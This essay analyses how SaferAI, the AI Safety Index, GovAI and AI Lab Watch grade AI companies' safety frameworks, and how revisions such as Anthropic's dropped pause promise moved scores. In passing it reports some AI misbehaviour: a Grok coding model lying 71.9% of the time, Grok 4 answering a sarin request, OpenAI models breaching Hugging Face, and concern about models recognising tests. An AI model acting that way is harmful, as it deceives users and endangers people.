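| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | F (0.35) | F (0) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0) | F (0.55) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.55) | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Every company that had a framework by July 2025 improved on its December 2024 grade. Meta and xAI clearly deserved higher grades, because they had gone from having no framework to having one. OpenAI's score more than doubled after it published a new version of its framework in April, but the new indicators and the change of reviewers could also have raised it. The panel did think the frameworks were slowly improving, so the grades are believable evidence of improvement, but not of how much the frameworks improved. The panel also concluded that nobody could be highly confident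 that any of the companies would prevent catastrophic risks.

The Future of Life Institute used the same four indicators in its July and December 2025 editions. It says that stable indicators let readers compare editions, and these two are a good test of that claim. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both predated June 24, when the Institute finished collecting evidence for the summer edition, and neither company replaced its framework before the winter edition. The panel still raised Anthropic's score by 0.50 and OpenAI's by 0.55. SaferAI's scores for the two companies changed by at most one point out of 100 over the same period.

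The panel's grade for the same text rose by about half a point, or one or two steps on the letter scale. Several changes could have caused this. Two new reviewers, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng, had joined the panel, the grading sheets now listed relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice for reference, and Anthropic had answered the Institute's survey for the first time that year.

Scores also rose for two companies that had not published frameworks. DeepSeek went from 0 to 0.55 and Z.ai from 0 to 0.88. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because the winter grading sheets also explained Chinese regulation in more detail and reviewers gave Z.ai credit for investing in its safety team. The panel also did not raise every score. Meta gained only 0.12 and xAI gained nothing.

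Google DeepMind's grade rose by 0.95, the largest increase of any company. The company had published a new version of its framework in September, and a reviewer praised the new version for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers. If the panel had also become about half a point more generous to the leading companies, the new text would account for roughly half of the increase, though this is only a rough guess. SaferAI kept Google DeepMind's score at 20%.

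The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they used the same four indicators, and six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served on the previous panel. The 2026 edition doesn't give average scores for frameworks, but the letter grades limit how much each average can have changed.

| Company | December 2025 score | Range implied by July 2026 grade | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
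| Anthropic | 2.65 | 2.7 to 3.0 | Up 0.05 to 0.35 |
| OpenAI | 2.55 | 2.3 to 2.7 | Down 0.25 to up 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.45 | 2.0 to 2.3 | Down 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Meta | 1.62 | 1.7 to 2.0 | Up 0.08 to 0.38 |
| xAI | 1.50 | 1.0 to 1.3 | Down 0.20 to 0.50 |

Anthropic's rise from C+ to B- may reflect a change of only 0.05. None of the five changes is clearly larger than the half point that Anthropic and OpenAI gained in 2025 without changing the text of their frameworks.

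### Higher grades for weaker commitments

The 2026 reviewers were unhappy with changes companies had made to their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic received the highest grade any company had been given for a framework, and all four companies scored much higher than in December 2024.

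Timing explains much of the apparent contradiction. The big increases came before the end of 2025, while Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. As GovAI explains, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. After this and other changes, the panel lowered its grades for Google DeepMind and xAI, kept OpenAI at C+, and raised only Anthropic's and Meta's grades among the companies with frameworks.

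In 2026, a reviewer objected that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. That clause was already in the April 2025 version, which two earlier panels had graded C and C+. The text had not become weaker between those reviews, so a change in grade in either direction would have been misleading.

The indicators may have made pauses less prominent as well. "Conditional pauses" was one of the eight headings in 2024, when reviewers found that no framework defined its conditions for pausing well enough. SaferAI's four parts have no separate heading for pauses, which are now less prominent on the grading sheet than, for example, risk thresholds. Reviewers can still give pauses as much weight as they like.

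Anthropic's framework may also have become more detailed but less binding. The 2026 reviewers considered it the most detailed of the group and praised its definitions, risk tiers, threat modeling and outside reviews of Risk Reports. A reviewer who cared most about these could raise the grade despite regretting the lost promise to pause, while another who thought the promise was the main point of the policy could lower it. The average would then be close to the previous score, and readers could not see the disagreement from the letter grade.

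Meta's grade rose for a similar reason. Reviewers praised its threat modeling but criticized it for keeping some thresholds secret and giving its board no power over deployment. They criticized xAI more harshly because they found no clear decision-maker or oversight body and considered its thresholds effectively non-binding.

The Institute could make future editions easier to compare by having each panel regrade an old framework alongside the new ones. If the panel gave the old text a higher grade than before, readers would know that the marking had changed. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has already provided an unplanned test of this kind, receiving C, C+ and C+ from three panels. The third grade is a less reliable comparison because OpenAI published its separate compliance framework on May 28, 2026, six days before the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

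## What revisions to the frameworks did to their scores

Graders keep changing their methods, so comparing a framework's old text with the new is the most direct way to tell whether it got better or worse. Stelling and colleagues did this for xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the grading in 2025. Both companies had loosened several commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, but it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, which was more important than any commitment the other two had loosened.

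### Telling a weaker commitment from a better one

A simple test is whether the revision lets the company do something the old text did not allow. If it doesn't, the company has only changed the wording. If it does, the commitment is looser, but the change could still be a correction, in which the company replaces a rule that did not work with one that serves the same purpose at least as well.

The text alone often can't settle which it is, so a grader needs other evidence.

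| Question | Suggests a correction | Suggests a weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Had the company reported a problem with the old rule? | Yes, with details | No |
| Was a model about to trigger the old rule? | No | Yes, or one already had |
| What replaced the rule? | Something that reduces the same risk | Nothing, or a statement of intent |
| What did the company do afterward? | At least as much as before | Less |

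The last question matters because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

A real change can be hard to classify as a fix or a weaker commitment. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in the first version of its policy, because staff were improving the tests. In October 2024, version 2.0 extended the interval to six months so that nobody would have to rush. The problem was real, but a two-week grace period would also have solved it. SaferAI still gave version 2.2 full marks for how often Anthropic tests, despite the looser promise.

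### xAI's August 2025 revision

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft, it committed to having outside red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test its safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. Reading about a filter is a poor substitute for trying to break it, and xAI doesn't even have to share the copies.

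xAI also replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments to outsiders. The graders objected to another change, from "qualified" red teams to "vetted and qualified" ones. This could be a sensible precaution, since anyone who receives unredacted safety documents could leak them. It matters little either way if xAI never has to invite anyone.

These changes lowered xAI's marks on five criteria, covering outside checks of safeguards, audits, incident procedures and information sharing. Stelling and colleagues give the direction of each change but not the earlier marks. Assuming the draft would have scored two steps higher on all five, its total would have been about 2.5 points higher. This rough guess is close to the two points xAI lost between SaferAI's July 2025 ratings and the later study.

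xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI then released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and later removed the thresholds from the final version. This timing is more worrying than the lost points. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

xAI's revision looks much more like a weakening than a correction, even if the draft thresholds it removed were not binding. xAI removed them about a month after releasing a model that exceeded them, and gave no clear reason. Its remaining numerical limits concern how often a model lies or answers restricted questions, not how capable it is.

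### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind made its capability thresholds less precise in September 2025. Version 2.0 had two cybersecurity thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and version 3.0 combined them into one. For automated AI research, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, while version 3.0 referred to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

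Suppose progress ran at one unit a year until 2024 and then rose to two. Under version 2.0's example, a model that produced this increase would have crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 omits the dates, so Google DeepMind could treat two units as the historical rate and not consider the threshold crossed until progress reached four.

The new threshold for weapons is harder to judge. Version 2.0 mentioned specific abilities, such as help with a self-replicating agent, while version 3.0 refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". A well-chosen scenario is closer to real harm than a list of abilities, so the change could be a correction, but readers would need to see the scenarios to know.

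Version 2.0 also listed what the company would monitor after release, including attempted misuse and the results of continued testing. Version 3.0 replaced this list with the term "post-market monitoring" and added the clause that allows comparisons with competitors' models.

Google DeepMind also stopped naming the bodies that review its decisions. Version 2.0 named three councils, including the AGI Safety Council, so a journalist or employee could ask whether one of them had reviewed a particular model. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function" without specifying which body that is. Stelling and colleagues lowered a mark because of this change, but their summary of the company's strengths still praises the three councils.

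Google DeepMind's total still stayed at 20%. Version 3.0 also covered more risks, including harmful manipulation, and SaferAI gives risk coverage a lot of weight. The last column of the table is only a rough estimate because it is based on SaferAI's marks for version 3.0 and the assumption that each change moved a mark by one step.

| Change | Criterion | Assumed earlier mark | Mark for version 3.0 | Effect on total |
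|---|---|---|---|---|
| More risks | Coverage of known risks | 50 | 75 | +1.25 |
| Less precise thresholds | Capability thresholds in words | 50 | 25 | −0.55 |
| Vaguer monitoring | Monitoring of safeguards | 75 | 50 | −0.50 |
| Less precise thresholds, comparison with competitors | Risk tolerance in words | 25 | 10 | −0.35 |
| Unnamed review bodies | Advisory committee | 25 | 10 | −0.13 |
| All changes | | | | About −0.3 |

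Under these assumptions, listing more dangers offsets most of the points a framework loses by weakening four commitments. A framework can therefore change a lot while its total score stays the same.

Google DeepMind had already loosened its framework after version 1.0 by making its safeguards depend on the whole industry adopting them, replacing a fixed schedule of evaluations with "regular" ones, and removing a target date for putting the framework into practice. Removing the date would be harmless if the company had already met it, but the other two changes give the company more freedom.

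### Earlier revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the graders listed only the changes that lowered the companies' scores. Readers can use these lists to find lost commitments, but not to tell whether a new version was better overall.

OpenAI lost marks in April 2025 for three changes from its 2023 framework. It dropped its emphasis on finding unknown dangers, removed safety drills, and added a clause that lets it take competitors' safeguards into account. If OpenAI had kept its earlier workstream on unknown dangers, and the graders had given it 50 for internal searches instead of 0, its total would have been 1.75 points higher, putting it ahead of Anthropic. Its list of dangers for further research only partly replaces the workstream, because the list covers dangers OpenAI already knows about.

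Anthropic's promise to pause had been getting weaker since 2023. The first version of its policy included planning for a pause, which the graders say would have earned version 2.2 a higher score. According to GovAI, the first version also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

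Some of Anthropic's other changes look more like corrections. The first version required a safety buffer so that its tests would warn of a dangerous model before developers had scaled up sixfold. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that nobody could predict it with confidence. A buffer that can't be predicted reliably offers little protection, although Anthropic could have replaced it with a cruder margin. In March 2025, version 2.1 made the policy more complete by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons.

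Version 2.2, in May 2025, is harder to defend. It narrowed the group of insiders, such as employees who might steal a model, that Anthropic's security had to stop. Stelling and colleagues describe this as lowering the requirement from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to less formidable ones. According to Anthropic's log, the old text already excluded the most formidable insiders and the new text excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised ones, which is also a weaker standard.

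Anthropic called the revision minor. It came roughly a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, which required that security standard. Anthropic may have realized that the old standard was unrealistic, but saying so before it had a model ready to release would have been more convincing. The change hardly affected the score, because one step on the criterion for describing security thresholds in words is worth only about 0.2 points.

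### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company no longer presented the policy as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also moved some of its most demanding standards, including security meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

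Anthropic's main reason was competition. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe.

The second reason was that the old policy gave staff an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

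Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, explained this reasoning further in a blog post. GovAI reports that he said the biggest change in the new policy was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He described how much effort Anthropic's existing protections had taken and wrote that the highest level of security on RAND's scale isn't currently possible. He also thought that sufficient regulation was unlikely.

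Anthropic's log supports the argument about incentives. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

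A critic could use the same facts to argue that Anthropic abolished a rule just before it would have applied. The replacement counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor, because it contains much of what an affirmative case would have. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a long section on misalignment, which argues from eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also discusses how the argument could fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

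### What GovAI and others made of it

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three choices if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own model added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best choice.

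Their argument is a good reason not to keep a promise that Anthropic did not intend to honor. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise completely, because Anthropic could have kept a narrower one, such as a promise to pause for up to three months while it told governments and competitors what it had found. A short pause would set Anthropic back much less than an indefinite one and still give others a chance to respond.

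Anthropic previously started with strict standards for future models and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts with looser standards and adopts stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched companies following the old approach would both have started from the strict standard, but under the new one each can wait indefinitely for the other to adopt it first.

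Anthropic partly addressed this problem by promising to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. One company's improvement could then spread to others. But some company still has to adopt each safeguard first, and the most important safeguards may be expensive.

GovAI also argues that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should push harder for it. It says Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work. GovAI also objects that although Anthropic discloses more in its new reports, it still chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

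GovAI also worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaker promises to pause at other companies by July, and one reviewer blamed Anthropic, but the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was the cause. OpenAI's clause about competitors, for instance, was almost a year older than version 3.0.

Dropping the pause clearly weakened the limits on what Anthropic may do, even though the company explained the change well and added something useful. Anthropic can now conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. As GovAI notes, this would attract much less attention than breaking a promise to pause.

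### What the promise was worth in points

Stelling and colleagues did not score version 3.0, but they praised Anthropic for explaining it. The effect of losing the pause is easy to estimate from their published weights, although the result is not a SaferAI score. Version 2.2 got 50 on the criterion for halting development. That criterion carries 20% of one part of risk analysis, which makes up 65% of the whole, and risk analysis is a quarter of the total. Lowering the mark to 0 therefore costs:

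0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 50 ≈ 1.6 points

Anthropic's score would fall from 34% to about 33%, slightly behind OpenAI's before rounding. Anthropic still makes some promises about its own safeguards, so a grader might give it 10 instead of 0, which would make the loss 1.3 points.

Anthropic could win these points back by moving up one step on each of two criteria. Moving from 25 to 50 for explaining which dangers it leaves out would add 1.25 points, and moving from 75 to 90 for external audits would add about 0.4. Together these gains would cancel the loss exactly. A company could therefore give up its promise to stop and keep the same total by explaining its scope better and hiring a more thorough auditor.

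The graders already gave halting 3.25% of the total, more than twice the weight of the average criterion. But because the total is a sum of 65 criteria, a company can compensate for almost any missing commitment with enough smaller ones. A grader who considers halting essential could cap the total, for example by giving no framework more than 25% without a firm promise to stop.

SaferAI's peer ceiling would not change either if Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all fell to 0 for halting. The highest mark would still be 50, because xAI also got 50 for a much vaguer promise.

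### Anthropic's later amendments

Anthropic amended the new policy several times within months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research and says Anthropic may still choose to pause | Mostly wording |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
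| 3.3 | May 26 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between reports | Unclear |

Version 3.1 clarified a threshold that version 3.0 had set at AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers could take this to mean either overall progress in AI abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said this did not significantly change the policy. But a model would probably reach the threshold later under the first meaning than under the second, because researchers could become twice as productive without doubling overall progress, for example if they were short of computing power.

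The statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause adds no commitment, since any company can do that. The Trust's new powers are more substantial because they let someone outside management start a review. They could add about 0.4 points to Anthropic's total if the graders raised its mark for outside oversight from 75 to 90.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. Some are specific enough to check. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

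A dated goal with a defined comparison is easier to judge than many of the binding promises in version 2.2. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and missing the deadline would not have broken any commitment. SaferAI's graders could reasonably give such goals some credit, but less than they would give a promise with a consequence for breaking it.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the pause was meant to let safety and security keep up with development. GovAI had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so this is evidence that the company will accept some delay without a rule requiring it.

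The pause is narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release. The policy did not require the pause, so it also gives outsiders no standard for judging whether the pause ends too soon. In the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation, which partly answers GovAI's complaint that Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

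### Other companies' revisions in 2026

OpenAI is still rewriting its Preparedness Framework to cover the safeguards it added for Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. The company does not appear to have published the new framework by early December.

The new version could score higher without any change in practice, because OpenAI's 2025 framework described so little of what Critical models would need. If a clear written security target raised that mark from 10 to 75, OpenAI would gain about half a point. More detail on the security measures for Critical models could add another 0.7. It will matter more whether OpenAI promises to keep the expensive monitoring or only says that it may use it.

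Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also updated their frameworks, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel raised only Meta's grade. SaferAI's weights suggest that a weaker promise to pause would lower these companies' total scores by different amounts. Meta scored 50 for halting in 2025, so losing the promise entirely would lower its total by 1.6 points, the same as for Anthropic. Google DeepMind had promised so little that it scored only 10, and it would lose about 0.3 points.

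### What a change log should record

Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish change logs that give reasons for their revisions, so that outsiders can tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding. Anthropic does more of this than most companies. Its website lists every version of its policy and provides redlines, which mark each change, for several of them. The August Risk Report also has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

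Even so, Anthropic's log lists no redline for version 3.0, the revision for which readers most needed help. A redline of a complete rewrite would be messy, but a table could clearly match each old commitment to its replacement. GovAI had to work out for itself that the new policy had dropped nuclear and radiological risks, and it found no explanation there. Under SaferAI's weights, a one-step drop for covering fewer known risks would lower the score by 1.25 points, nearly as much as losing the pause.

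A good log would give the old text, the new text and the reason for each change. It would also record whether any current model, including those the company uses only internally, would have triggered the old rule. When xAI removed its thresholds, it would then have had to mention Grok 4's cybersecurity results, and when Anthropic narrowed its security standard, it would have had to explain how close Claude Opus 4 was to release. This would take a company very little work, since it should know whether its models trigger a rule before it changes that rule.

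## What a score measures and why graders disagree

Anthropic's framework scored 34% and Cohere's 8%, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are four times as safe. A grade could measure any of four things:

1. what a company has promised in writing
2. whether the promised practices would work
3. whether the company keeps its promises
4. how likely its models are to cause serious harm

Stelling and colleagues measure only what companies have promised in writing. They acknowledge that a company can score well with a badly designed process, or with a good one that it never follows.

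### From promises to safe models

Suppose one company will add safeguards once a model can break into 30 of 100 well-defended test networks, while its competitor will wait until a model can break into 95. If models become dangerous at 30, the competitor will act much too late. But the two thresholds are equally measurable, so they would earn the same mark for measurability. Companies earn marks under a separate criterion for showing that their thresholds keep risk within their tolerance. That criterion should help identify some bad choices, but it makes up only 3.25% of the total score.

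Companies also break promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published a card in August. None of this affected xAI's score, and the graders gave it 75 for telling the public about risks.

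Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in much the same way that spring. Google DeepMind scored only 25 for telling the public about risks. xAI had behaved similarly but scored three times as high because it had promised more.

xAI's August framework also set a firm limit for releasing a model, which had to lie less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, describes what happened a week later. xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Its model card argued that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, but the framework made no exception for coding models.

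xAI's safeguards were weaker than its documents suggested, too. Its card for Grok 4 reported that the model answered at most 1% of harmful queries in its tests. According to the same post, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions for making sarin after xAI published the card. A grader reading only the framework could not have discovered this.

xAI has since improved its reporting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities, and refers to the company's newer framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found serious gaps in its testing, including a lack of data on automated AI research.

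Even a company that keeps good promises may have dangerous models, because the danger also depends on what the models can do. Anthropic scored highest, and by 2026 its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. Cohere scored lowest, but its models are much less capable and probably pose much less catastrophic risk. OpenAI came second, and its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The developers of the most capable models also have the most opportunities for such accidents, so that incident doesn't show that frameworks are useless. But nobody seems to have tested whether higher scores lead to fewer incidents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a link between better frameworks and lower risk.

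### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but other graders put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. One of them was AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

| Grading | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2025 | Commitments in frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Actions that improve safety | 20% | 5% |
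| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Six areas of practice | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Frameworks only | 2.45 | 1.62 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Six areas of practice | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Frameworks only | C | C- |

Much of the disagreement arises because graders count different things. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions companies could take and collected public information on what they were doing. He gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta 0% for both. Stelling and colleagues point out that the broader gradings also include safety research and model cards.

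The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 support this explanation. Google DeepMind's and Meta's grades for frameworks were only one step apart, but Google DeepMind got a B- for information sharing and Meta got a D+. Stanford University (2025), which scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, also found Meta "quite opaque", even though Meta is a major developer of open models.

SaferAI scored Meta's framework less than a point above Google DeepMind's. Meta gained about 2.8 points on Google DeepMind for risk modeling and 1.6 for its risk tolerance, while Google DeepMind gained 2.5 points for how it handles known risks and about 1.8 for its safeguards. The other differences were smaller. A grader who gave more weight to safeguards than to risk modeling could rank Google DeepMind first from the two frameworks alone.

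Different weights can't easily explain the framework grades from December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind 0.83 grade points ahead of Meta, almost a full letter. Its reviewers used the same four parts as SaferAI and much of the same evidence. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind's largest lead over Meta in any part was seven points out of 100, in risk treatment, so changing the weights of the parts couldn't put it further ahead than that. The reviewers must also have weighed the details within each part differently or judged the same passages differently. They may also have been influenced by Google DeepMind's safety research, which appeared elsewhere in their evidence.

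AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index are not fully independent. In the Index's section on existential safety, the Future of Life Institute uses tracking of technical safety research by Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch. The agreement between the two about Google DeepMind is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

### Broader grades have their own problems

A grader that looks beyond the framework can learn more about what a company does, but it relies mostly on what the company chooses to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't always tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little.

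Some of its indicators are also questionable measures of safety. A company can earn credit for information sharing by answering the Institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did in 2026. It can also earn credit by endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject the ban and still manage its current models well.

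Percentages from different graders can't be compared directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies' disclosed behavior against eight commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. SaferAI gave OpenAI's safety framework 33%. Both scores can be accurate, because OpenAI could keep most of its White House commitments while having a framework with many gaps.

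In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a commenter asked what a score of 37% meant, one of the site's designers replied that the numbers help readers find where companies differ most. This seems a reasonable use, and a much more modest one than ranking companies by safety. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

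### How companies responded

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME in July 2025 that the new reports from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true of SaferAI's ratings, which covered only frameworks. The objection applies less to the Future of Life Institute, which looked at six areas and gave the company a C- overall.

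Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, agreed that Google did some good safety research but attributed its low score to how few solid commitments it made. The two sides hardly disagree about the facts, but Google DeepMind wants credit for everything it does and SaferAI counts only what the company has committed to keep doing. Google DeepMind could settle much of the argument by writing more of its existing practices into its framework.

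Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME, and companies seem to have said little else in public about their scores.

### How much the order depends on the weights

SaferAI gives each of its four parts 25% of the total. The table shows how the total changes if a grader leaves out one part and weights the other three equally. Only the first column of scores comes from SaferAI, and the others were calculated separately from its published scores.

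| Company | SaferAI's total | Without identification | Without analysis | Without treatment | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| G42 | 24 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Meta | 21 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
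| Amazon | 18 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| xAI | 16 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 16.0 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 |

Without governance, OpenAI passes Anthropic for first place, G42 falls from third to fifth, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie. OpenAI also leads whenever governance counts for less than about 19% of the score, if the other three parts share the remaining weight equally.

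The middle of the ranking is even less stable. Microsoft passes both Meta and Google DeepMind if identification is left out, and xAI can finish anywhere from fifth to ninth. But Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column, and Magic, Naver and Cohere always come last. The broad groups are therefore much more reliable than the exact places.

### How reliable the marks are

SaferAI's small team of graders discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, but they don't report how often they disagreed at first. Researchers usually measure agreement by having two people score the same material separately, then calculating how much more often they agree than they would by chance. SaferAI's reviewers instead checked scores that a colleague had already given, which probably pulled their judgments toward those scores.

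Different people gave the initial marks for governance and for the other three parts, and one may have been more generous than the other. The reviewers checked for consistency between companies, but that wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Some of the difference between the peer ceilings for governance (75%) and risk analysis (39%) could therefore come from the graders.

Random errors in individual marks partly cancel in the total. If marks are typically off by 10 points and all 65 criteria count equally, the total is typically off by 10/√65, or about 1.2 points, and the difference between two companies by about 1.8 points. SaferAI's unequal weights would make both figures somewhat larger. The one-point leads of Anthropic over OpenAI and Meta over Google DeepMind are too small to trust, but Anthropic's 13-point lead over Meta is not. This calculation doesn't cover consistent errors, such as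 a tendency to mark one company generously.

G42's score is the obvious one to check, because SaferAI helped write its framework. Even if the graders were fair, G42 may have had an advantage, since people who know what a rubric rewards can help a company write a document that fits it. Meta would take third place if G42's marks were about an eighth too high. An outside grader could regrade G42's framework without much work.

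The best safeguard is SaferAI's practice of publishing a quotation and its reasoning for every score. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't check its results as closely. But published reasoning doesn't show how someone else would have scored the same passage. SaferAI could find out by asking three outsiders to score a random tenth of the 780 entries without seeing the original scores.

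### Limits that GovAI's rubric shares

Alaga and colleagues list six limitations of the GovAI rubric. SaferAI's more detailed method fixes some of them.

| Limitation of the GovAI rubric | Does SaferAI's method fix it? |
|---|---|
| Grades don't tell a company how to improve | Mostly, because each score comes with suggestions |
| Criteria are hard to measure objectively | Partly, through checklists |
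| Graders need scarce expertise | No |
| The criteria probably miss something important | No, and they barely cover feasibility |
| Neighboring grades are hard to tell apart | No, since 25 means "partially addressed" and 50 "moderately addressed" |
| All criteria count equally | Yes, but other experts could dispute the weights |

The shortage of expertise also makes it hard to find graders who haven't influenced one another. Stein-Perlman, for instance, helped review six companies' policies in 2023. Alaga and colleagues think governments should ultimately decide whether frameworks are adequate, with help from academia and civil society, because companies should not "grade their own homework". But governments would have to hire from the same small group of experts, at least at first.

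### Whether the standard is fair

Companies could object that AI safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, while aviation and nuclear power developed their standards over decades. On this view, the scores are low mostly because the field is young.

Stelling and colleagues accept part of this objection and call their benchmark aspirational. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect frameworks to offer the same kind of assurance that risk management provides in other dangerous industries. They also cite the peer ceiling of 54% as evidence that companies could do much better now.

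The median framework scored 18%. At least one company has already earned the marks behind 36 of the 82 points it missed, so inexperience is a poor excuse for missing them. Inexperience is a much better excuse for missing the other 46, which no company has earned. Even so, some of those would be easy to get, such as the marks for promising not to interfere with an evaluator's report.

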